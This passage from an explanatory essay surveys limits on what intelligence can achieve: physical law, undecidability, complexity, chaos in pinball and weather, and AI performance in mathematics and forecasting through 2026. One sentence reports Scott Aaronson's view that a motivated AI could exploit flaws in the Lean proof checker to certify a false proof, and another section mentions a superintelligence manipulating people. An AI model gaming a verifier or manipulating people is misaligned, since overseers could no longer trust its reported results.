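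Whether this counts as changing the laws depends on what we call a law. The field's equations would be the same inside and outside the bubble, just as the laws that govern water are the same before and after it freezes. By the definition of physical law used here, the electron's mass would therefore be a local condition, like the ban on faster-than-light travel in Vinge's Slow Zone. The machine would have changed something we had mistaken for a law, and the actual laws would have determined which changes were possible.

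The bubble would also destroy the machine that made it, and no signal could catch up with its edge to steer it. Starting one would not be easy either. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays had been colliding for billions of years with more energy than any accelerator could produce, and our vacuum had survived.

Engineers can make milder changes of this sort inside materials. A superconductor keeps out a magnetic field except in a thin layer at its surface, as if the particles of light inside had acquired mass. Someone who could take measurements only inside a superconductor might well infer a different law of magnetism.

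### Everything the laws do not forbid

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if some change could never be brought about, no matter what anyone knew, that would itself be a regularity of nature, and there would have to be an explanation for it. The regularity would therefore be a law, and the change would be forbidden after all.

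If the principle is true, intelligence could achieve a great deal. No known law makes ageing incurable or stops people from living around other stars. On Deutsch's view, only ignorance keeps us from doing these things. But the principle doesn't cover anything the laws forbid. If the second law holds, no amount of knowledge will reduce the entropy of the universe. One of Asimov's computers declares that "no problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances", which goes much further than Deutsch does.

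Critics can object that Deutsch's argument depends on a very broad idea of what a law is. Philosophers have long distinguished laws from regularities that merely happen to hold. In a standard example, there is no mile-wide solid sphere of either uranium-235 or gold. The uranium sphere is impossible because it would explode long before anyone finished it. The gold sphere would weigh about 42 billion tonnes, roughly 200,000 times as much as all the gold ever mined. Perhaps nobody will ever make one, but that would be an accident of history rather than a law.

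Deutsch can reply that someone with the right knowledge could make the gold sphere, and he may be right. That reply is weaker for a task that needs more matter or time than the universe supplies. Checking 10^200 possibilities one at a time breaks no obvious law, but by Lloyd's estimate the whole observable universe could have performed only about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. To keep his principle, Deutsch would have to count the amount of matter within reach as part of the laws. He could do that, but the principle would then be true largely by definition. It would also leave out competition for resources, since two projects that are each achievable may need the same star.

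Meeting the condition "given the right knowledge" is also most of the difficulty. If the laws of physics allow a material that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, then by Deutsch's principle someone who knew enough could make it. But we can't use the principle to work out whether the laws allow such a material, or how long even a superintelligence would take to find out.

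## Which problems can no reasoner solve?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has for years described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. If he means this literally, a capable enough system should be able to solve every problem that has an answer. Mathematics is a good test of this idea because a mathematician needs no laboratory and other people can check a proof.

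### Problems that fell in 2025 and 2026

High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By the end of 2025 they were solving problems mathematicians had designed for top experts, and in 2026 they moved on to problems nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's work on the unit distance problem (how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart) as a significant autonomous contribution. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow break down. In October it released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast method can approximate the best answer to a problem.

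On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, or VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since 1979. If the proofs stand, anyone who said in 2024 that either problem was beyond AI's reach was proved wrong within three years. These results are the best evidence for Hassabis's second step.

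The proofs haven't all been checked to the same degree. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The Riemann proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has passed three independently written checkers. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

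A machine check can mislead if the checker has a bug, or if the formal statement differs from the one people care about. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in the proof checker Lean to prove something false. He still bets that the Riemann proof is correct, because nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several AI results without one have failed.

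The other results are less secure. Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that a sign error invalidated OpenAI's partial result on the Hodge conjecture. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, and specialists including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, have studied it closely. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026), Awan still called OpenAI's work on the fluid equations a proposed solution at the end of September, and Genewein and colleagues specify that this work concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it.

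### The halting problem

Some problems will stay unsolved however far this progress goes, for reasons of logic. Alan Turing found the best-known example in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and programmers would like a tester, H, that takes any program and any input and always gives the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs forever". Turing's result is that H cannot exist. In modern terms, the argument goes like this:

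1. Suppose that someone has written H.
2. Use it to write another program, D, whose input is the text of some program P. D runs H to find out whether P would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If H's verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text.
5. If H's verdict on this run is "halts", D loops forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

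The argument holds however clever H's author was and however fast H runs. It applies to every reasoner that a computer program could imitate, which includes all reasoners if thinking is a form of computation.

The theorem rules out a single method that can correctly tell whether any given program will halt. Most programs that people write are much easier to judge. For example, a program that only prints "hello" clearly halts. A tester that may also answer "don't know" can be right every time it gives a verdict, and Microsoft researchers built one to look for drivers that could freeze Windows.

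The hard cases matter because a program can encode a mathematical question. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, and nobody knows whether it does. A similar program could search for a violation of the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof is correct, that program will run forever, so a halting question that nobody could answer for generations now has an answer.

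Turing also assumed unlimited memory. A machine with *b* bits of memory has only $2^b$ possible states, so a program that has taken more than $2^b$ steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. This makes it possible in principle to decide whether any program on such a machine stops, but with only 300 bits the test could take about $10^{90}$ steps, so it is of little practical use.

### Gödel's theorem

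Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. In the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936, the first incompleteness theorem is:

> Let T be a consistent formal theory that proves the elementary facts of addition and multiplication, and whose axioms a computer program can list. Then there is a sentence in T's language that T neither proves nor refutes.

A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's example amounts to "T does not prove this sentence". If T proved it, the proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove that a proof exists, which is the sentence's negation. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

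This gap is specific to T. Anyone can add the missing sentence to T as an axiom, but the theorem then gives a different sentence that the enlarged theory cannot prove. A reasoner can keep adding axioms indefinitely, but no program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every question of arithmetic.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people can see that the Gödel sentence of a theory T is true even though T cannot prove it, so human minds must be able to do more than any program. The usual reply, which is convincing, is that we know the sentence is true only if we know that T is consistent, and we would not know that for a theory rich enough to describe a human mathematician.

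Researchers have been measuring how close such gaps are to ordinary questions. The Busy Beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* internal states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. BB(5) is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved only in 2024. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot settle the value of BB(8000). Aaronson reports that in October 2026 a series of improvements, made by people with help from AI, lowered the 8000 to 230. AI helped show that the limit applies at a smaller *n* than anyone had proved before, but it did not escape the limit.

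### Easy to check, hard to find

A problem can also have an answer that takes too long to find. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

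Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers needed another 14 months, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, to prove that no shorter trip exists. Deciding whether there is a trip within a given distance is among the hardest problems in NP, since a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

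If P equals NP, every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find, in this technical sense. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, partly because people have looked for fast algorithms for half a century without success. A proof that they differ would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. As of early December 2026, there was no such proof.

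A conjecture deserves less trust than a theorem, as a recent case shows. A central problem in NP, 3-SAT, asks whether some setting of *n* switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, holds that the time needed to solve the worst cases must grow exponentially with *n*. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies rely on it. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have refuted it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean has confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis and Ryan Williams, who had doubted it for years, were helping to organise an independent review in November.

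Even if the refutation stands, it makes no real problem easier. Aaronson gives the time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $e^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$. Even with $10^{100}$ switches, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 15. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only with more than $10^{10{,}000}$ switches. A proof that P equals NP could be just as useless, since it could rest on an algorithm that takes $n^{1{,}000}$ steps.

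The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also leave open whether P = NP, because they concern the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. But *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

Some limits of this kind don't depend on any unproven conjecture. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, deciding who wins from a given position takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. A superintelligence could play extremely well on a huge board, but it couldn't have a fast method that correctly decides the winner from every position.

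### A million times faster

Exhaustive search over *n* yes-or-no choices means testing $2^n$ combinations. Because $2^{20}$ is about a million, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

| Choices | A billion tests a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

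A better method can speed up a search far more than a faster machine can. Suppose someone has 100 numbers and wants to know whether some of them add up to a given total. There are $2^{100}$ selections to try. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni found that one can instead split the numbers into two groups of 50, list the $2^{50}$ sums that each group can make, and look for a sum from each list that together make the total. If both lists are sorted, the slower computer in the table could finish in a month or two, given an enormous memory.

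Their idea doubled the size of the problem a computer can manage, while a millionfold gain in speed adds only 20 to that size. This is a clear case of intelligence achieving what brute force cannot. But the new method still takes exponential time, so doubling the size again would require another idea, which may not exist.

### Gwern's reply

Some writers infer from results like these that AI will never be much more capable than people. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against them, including Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI.

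Gwern answers that complexity theory mostly describes exact methods in the worst case, which people rarely meet. Companies routinely solve large problems that are intractable in theory, and researchers have found the best route through 85,900 cities. This argument holds for problems that nobody tried to make hard, but not for codes, whose designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every instance. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* described a world in which AI delivers most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remain unbreakable. Aaronson has since written that he is "virtually certain" AI companies are holding back cryptographic discoveries, but Basu and Sabin report that no AI has publicly broken a widely used modern code.

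Approximate answers are often good enough, as Gwern also argues. Researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Other problems are hard even to approximate closely. One, called Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the proofs in OpenAI's October release are correct, no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Sometimes an approximation is useless. A password with one wrong letter won't open an account, and a single wrong sign invalidated the result on the Hodge conjecture.

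Gwern's best point is that people can often change the problem. A robot that navigates a warehouse badly does much better once someone puts barcodes on the floor. The US National Security Agency, he notes, reads encrypted messages by stealing keys and bugging computers, without having to solve the mathematics. No theorem limits how many such detours a superintelligence could find. But they help only when a substitute is acceptable, so they don't help a mathematician who wants to know whether P equals NP.

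His argument from speed is weaker. He says that faster hardware and more careful programming might let one agent handle problems twice or ten times as large as another. If difficulty grows with the square of a problem's size, a millionfold gain in speed multiplies the manageable size by 1,000, but in exhaustive search it adds only the same 20 choices as before.

Gwern also quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To defeat us, machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours. This refutes the claim that complexity will hold AI to a human level. It doesn't help Hassabis, because a shared limit still puts some problems out of reach of both people and machines.

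### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorem, which Towell used against Chollet's ball, shows that no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. This seems to undermine the idea of a general problem solver. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996, and a year later he and William Macready proved one for all search methods that never test the same option twice.

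Across all possible sequences of binary digits, no method of predicting the next digit is right more often than any other. Suppose a machine reads the digits 0101010101 and has to predict the eleventh. Two sequences of 11 binary digits begin this way, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The same holds for every other set of ten opening digits. Across all 2,048 sequences, a machine that continues the patterns it sees is therefore right 1,024 times, and so is a machine that always predicts the opposite.

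François Chollet used the theorem in 2017 to argue that no intelligence is truly general, and that each kind is specialised for certain problems. The reply to Towell applies here too, because the problems people meet are not an even sample of all possible ones. Compression shows how uneven the sample is. Any method can shorten at most about one in a thousand of all possible sequences by more than ten binary digits, yet photographs, books and weather records compress well because the processes that produce them follow regular laws.

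Chollet is right that a solver's success depends on how well its assumptions match its world, and logic cannot prove that past regularities will continue. But the theorem sets no upper limit on the ability of a solver whose assumptions do match, and all its rivals must rely on assumptions too.

### The problems still open

None of these theorems explains most of what AI fails to solve today. Companies tend to announce their successes without saying how often they failed. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI gave no figure for unsuccessful attempts. For the October release, according to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly 10 percent, using around three hours of heavy computing for each one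 solved.

Epoch AI built a public test to measure such success rates. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose as the hardest and most interesting of the unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from five models that each had one attempt and $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000, Astra solved 5. By 29 October, the date of the latest count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17, many of them through OpenAI's October release, and 51 were still open.

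The test is harder than finding a proof, because the model must also write the proof in Lean. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Failure at $300 is also weak evidence that a system can't solve a problem, and even weaker evidence that no reasoner can. Astra proved one of the conjectures in a later attempt that cost $363.

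## How far ahead can any mind predict?

A mathematician who fails to prove a conjecture may succeed by thinking longer, because the problem is fully stated from the start. Predicting an event also requires facts about the present, and in many systems a tiny error in those facts soon makes the forecast wrong.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Nothing would be uncertain to it, he wrote, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that Laplace's mind would need perfect information. They consider a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but must still obey physical law. It could know the present only approximately. In a chaotic system, where small differences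 in the starting state grow exponentially, approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict even the approximate future for long.

### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers three disks at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gap $L$ between any two is 5 centimetres. The aim is to launch a ball so that it bounces among the disks for as long as possible.

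Suppose that two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart.

1. They hit the disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, the surface at those points faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least $d/R$.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by twice that angle, or at least $2d/R$.
3. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least $2Ld/R$ apart.

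With Heninger's measurements, $2L/R$ is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After $N$ bounces, an initial error $d_0$ has become at least

$$d_N = 5^N d_0$$

An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12. An error of 2.4 centimetres is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk could miss it completely. These figures assume that each bounce multiplies the error by five, which is cautious because it ignores that the balls are already moving apart when they reach the next disk. Allowing for this raises the factor to nearly seven.

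Measuring the launch more precisely helps surprisingly little:

| Error at launch | About the size of | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 metres | the width of a hair | 2.9 |
| 10^-10 metres | an atom | 11.4 |
| 10^-16 metres | a millionth of an atom | 20.0 |

Each millionfold improvement in measurement lets us predict about nine more bounces. More intelligence doesn't change this, because the rules of the game are simple geometry that anyone with a computer can already apply perfectly.

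Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how small the errors in position and momentum can be together, but a heavy object can still have a very small error in both position and speed. Heninger overstates this limit in saying that quantum mechanics makes it impossible in principle to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram pinball travelling at a metre a second, a rough calculation puts the smallest useful error in position at about 10^-17 metres, a ten-millionth of the width of an atom. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the ball's path could be predicted for 21 or 22 bounces. Heat and microscopic roughness would make it extraordinarily hard to get near that number.

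After about 22 bounces, quantum mechanics gives only a probability of finding the ball in each part of the table. Heninger thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not predict which outcome we will observe. The correction changes the number of bounces, but his argument that a limit exists still holds.

A physicist who can no longer predict the ball's position could still calculate some statistics, such as what fraction of launches will last for 30 bounces. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such patterns. In more complicated systems, though, the statistics themselves can drift chaotically.

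### Two weeks of weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos in 1961, when he restarted a simple computer weather model from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. People often credit Lorenz with the estimate that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

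In 1969 Lorenz suggested that weather forecasts might have a fixed limit, however good the instruments became. Better observations always extend a prediction in pinball, where errors double at a fixed rate. But small features of the weather change faster than large ones, so an error in a single cloud quickly spoils the forecast for the cloud's surroundings, then more slowly for the region. In the standard theory of turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can observe, they gain only about 63 percent as much extra time as they did from the previous halving. Infinitely many halvings would together gain only 2.7 times as much time as the first.

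Vonich and Hakim report that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged. More realistic simulations put the limit of weather prediction at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within this range. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on decades of weather records and does not solve the equations of physics. In DeepMind's tests, it beat the leading physical model on about 90 percent of measures for forecasts of up to ten days and produced each forecast in less than a minute. Such comparisons can overstate the skill of machine-learning models, which often keep their average error low by blurring small features. GraphCast blurs less than most of them. According to Vonich and Hakim, its ten-day forecasts contain only 7 percent less variation than the physical model's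 analysis of the real atmosphere.

GraphCast is still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim ran it from pairs of nearly identical starting states. After the third day, the differences between the paired forecasts doubled about once a day.

### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim then used GraphCast to ask whether any starting state would produce a good forecast far beyond two weeks. They proceeded as follows:

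1. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at some time in 2020 and ran a two-day forecast from it.
2. They compared the forecast with the weather that actually followed.
3. They worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error.
4. They made those changes, repeated the process up to 100 times, then lengthened the forecast by three days and started again.

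The experiment covered two starting times on every day of the year, 732 in all, with forecasts of up to 14 days. For 61 of those times, the forecasts ran to 32 days. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. By the usual standard, the 61 longer forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33.

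No forecaster could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding each starting state required data on the weather it was supposed to predict. Pinball shows why hindsight is so powerful. Someone who films 12 bounces can work out where the ball started to within about the width of an atom, because a ball from anywhere else would have taken a visibly different path. Each bounce amplifies small differences in starting position, which ruins prediction but makes it easier to reconstruct the start once the bounces are over.

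The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in weather records, so a forecaster in 2020 had no way to pick the better starting state from the many others that fitted the observations. Vonich and Hakim also added the average of all 732 adjustments, the part that did not depend on the date, to the starting states, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. They needed more precise arithmetic for the longer forecasts because the adjustments had become too fine for the usual 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant figures.

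Some of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the method because GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them.

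Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation of their results is that the real atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days on large scales. If it had the kind of fixed limit Lorenz described, no starting state should have produced a good forecast for that long. This is reasonable evidence against a fixed limit of two weeks, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how much of the success came from correcting the model. Even if they are right, such long forecasts would be very hard to make in practice. If errors double every day, a 30-day forecast as good as a ten-day one needs starting errors about a million times smaller.

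### Elections, wars and oil prices

There is no equation for politics that would allow a calculation like Heninger's, so the best available evidence comes from checking whether more capable forecasters keep getting better results.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events like elections. They think that geopolitical events have a high irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove, just as nobody can expect to call a coin correctly more than 70 percent of the time if it lands heads 70 percent of the time. They think trained people are "essentially near that limit".

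Forecasters near such a limit are hard to tell apart. Suppose a government has a 70 percent chance of winning an election, on the best reading of all the available evidence. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over many questions like this, a forecaster who always says 70 percent will average 0.21, and nobody with the same evidence can do better. One who always says 80 percent will average 0.22. It would take more than 300 such questions to tell with reasonable confidence which forecaster was better.

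The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won:

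| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, but individual professionals took the top four places in a ranking of every person and bot.

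In a less controlled contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI finished first for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions covered topics such as the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

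A third comparison uses superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat.

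Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the prediction-market prices they are shown, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten those prices by August. The two that came closest were the best AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. That could mean market prices are already near the limit of predictability, or only that both forecasters relied on those prices or on the same public information.

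*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting among those that events have falsified or soon will. It may soon be falsified, but the evidence so far shows AI catching up with the best human forecasters, not surpassing them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a tie, but we would also see one while AI passed through the human level on its way up. If the bots' scores level off over the next few years, the case for a limit will be much stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor also made their prediction hard to test by not specifying how much to allow for small human errors, such as stating probabilities slightly too high or too low.

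Some evidence suggests the limit is further away. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. In Heninger's pinball, the same fivefold increase, from 12 bounces to 60, would require a starting error more than 10^33 times smaller. Skill evidently extends the range of prediction much more in human affairs than in pinball, at least up to the level of the best human forecasters. AI can also use evidence that human forecasters seldom have time to find. According to Telling the Future, one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. As with the coin, a forecaster with more information may have a lower irreducible error.

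Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions that matter most for planning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) points out that a government deciding on a policy wants to know what will happen with and without it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at such questions.

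### Control without prediction

People usually want a forecast so that they can do something about the future, but they can often do so without one. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter raises this objection, observing that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever weather comes. Someone building a roof, for example, doesn't need a forecast, only knowledge of how heavy the rain and snow can get, which is the kind of statistical fact that can be known even when the weather is chaotic.

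Professional pinball players also avoid chaos where they can. Heninger reports that they catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where it is unpredictable. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A reply in the forum thread *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that "controlling" usually means avoiding such situations. Both are right, because nobody can master the three disks by forecasting alone, but a player can get a very high score without mastering them.

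A machine could even control the ball among the disks. Suppose it can measure the ball's position to within a millimetre and nudge the ball after every bounce. The error grows to five millimetres in one bounce, and the machine then corrects it back to one. The machine can therefore keep the ball among the disks indefinitely without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces applies only to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone.

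Chaos can even reduce the energy needed to steer a system, because a small push has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA engineers wanted to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet, but it had little fuel left. They used small, well-timed burns to guide it through a series of close passes by the Moon, whose gravity supplied most of the change in course. It reached the comet in 1985. The engineers could predict each pass well enough to choose the next burn, and they corrected the course as they went.

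This reply defeats any argument that a superintelligence must be weak because much of the world is chaotic. Another LessWrong commenter points out that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Such plans are common. For example, a vaccination campaign can end an epidemic even though nobody can tell who would have caught the disease without it.

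But steering requires continued contact with the system and corrections that arrive faster than the errors grow. A machine that could nudge the pinball only after every third bounce would have to correct errors 125 times as large as the ones it started with. Buffers have limits too, since a roof built for the heaviest snow on record may collapse under a heavier snowfall. None of these methods lets anyone choose an action today that will bring about one particular event decades later in a chaotic system with no further intervention, because that would require a long-range forecast.

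Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos could also protect people from manipulation. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies microscopic differences into different decisions. If it does, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond. The protection would still be limited because, as a commenter replies, people manipulate one another all the time without predicting each other's thoughts, and a manipulator who stays in touch can adjust to each response.

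Deliberate randomness is a better defence, at least in some games. A person who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die loses only a third of the rounds on average against any opponent who can't see or influence the die. If the person picks by instinct, a clever opponent can look for patterns and win more often.

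## What cannot be had by thinking alone?

A forecaster who lacks facts can sometimes collect them, but this takes instruments, time and often other people's help. People disagree about how much a superintelligence could do just by thinking harder about the facts it already had.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* suggests that thinking alone could do a great deal. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night, stars begin to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, one star every second or so. People read the changes as binary digits. After a month and a half, the changes stop, leaving a grid of about 4.2 million bits. Another grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

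The grids are frames of a video, sent by beings who turn out to be slow and not very bright. From the first frame, researchers guess that they are looking at objects in five-dimensional space. The second shows that some of the objects move, and the third shows how their speeds change. The fifth looks almost exactly as the researchers expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity and be directly considering it by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

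Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is very high. A thousand ideally informative bits could pick out one theory from about 10^301. He is right that people often hear that a limit exists and assume, without reason, that it is near the level they are used to.

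A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that most bits are not informative, and that far too many theories would fit three frames. Three is the smallest number that can reveal an acceleration at all. If the apple is at heights $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in frames a time $t$ apart, its average acceleration is

$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{t^2}$$

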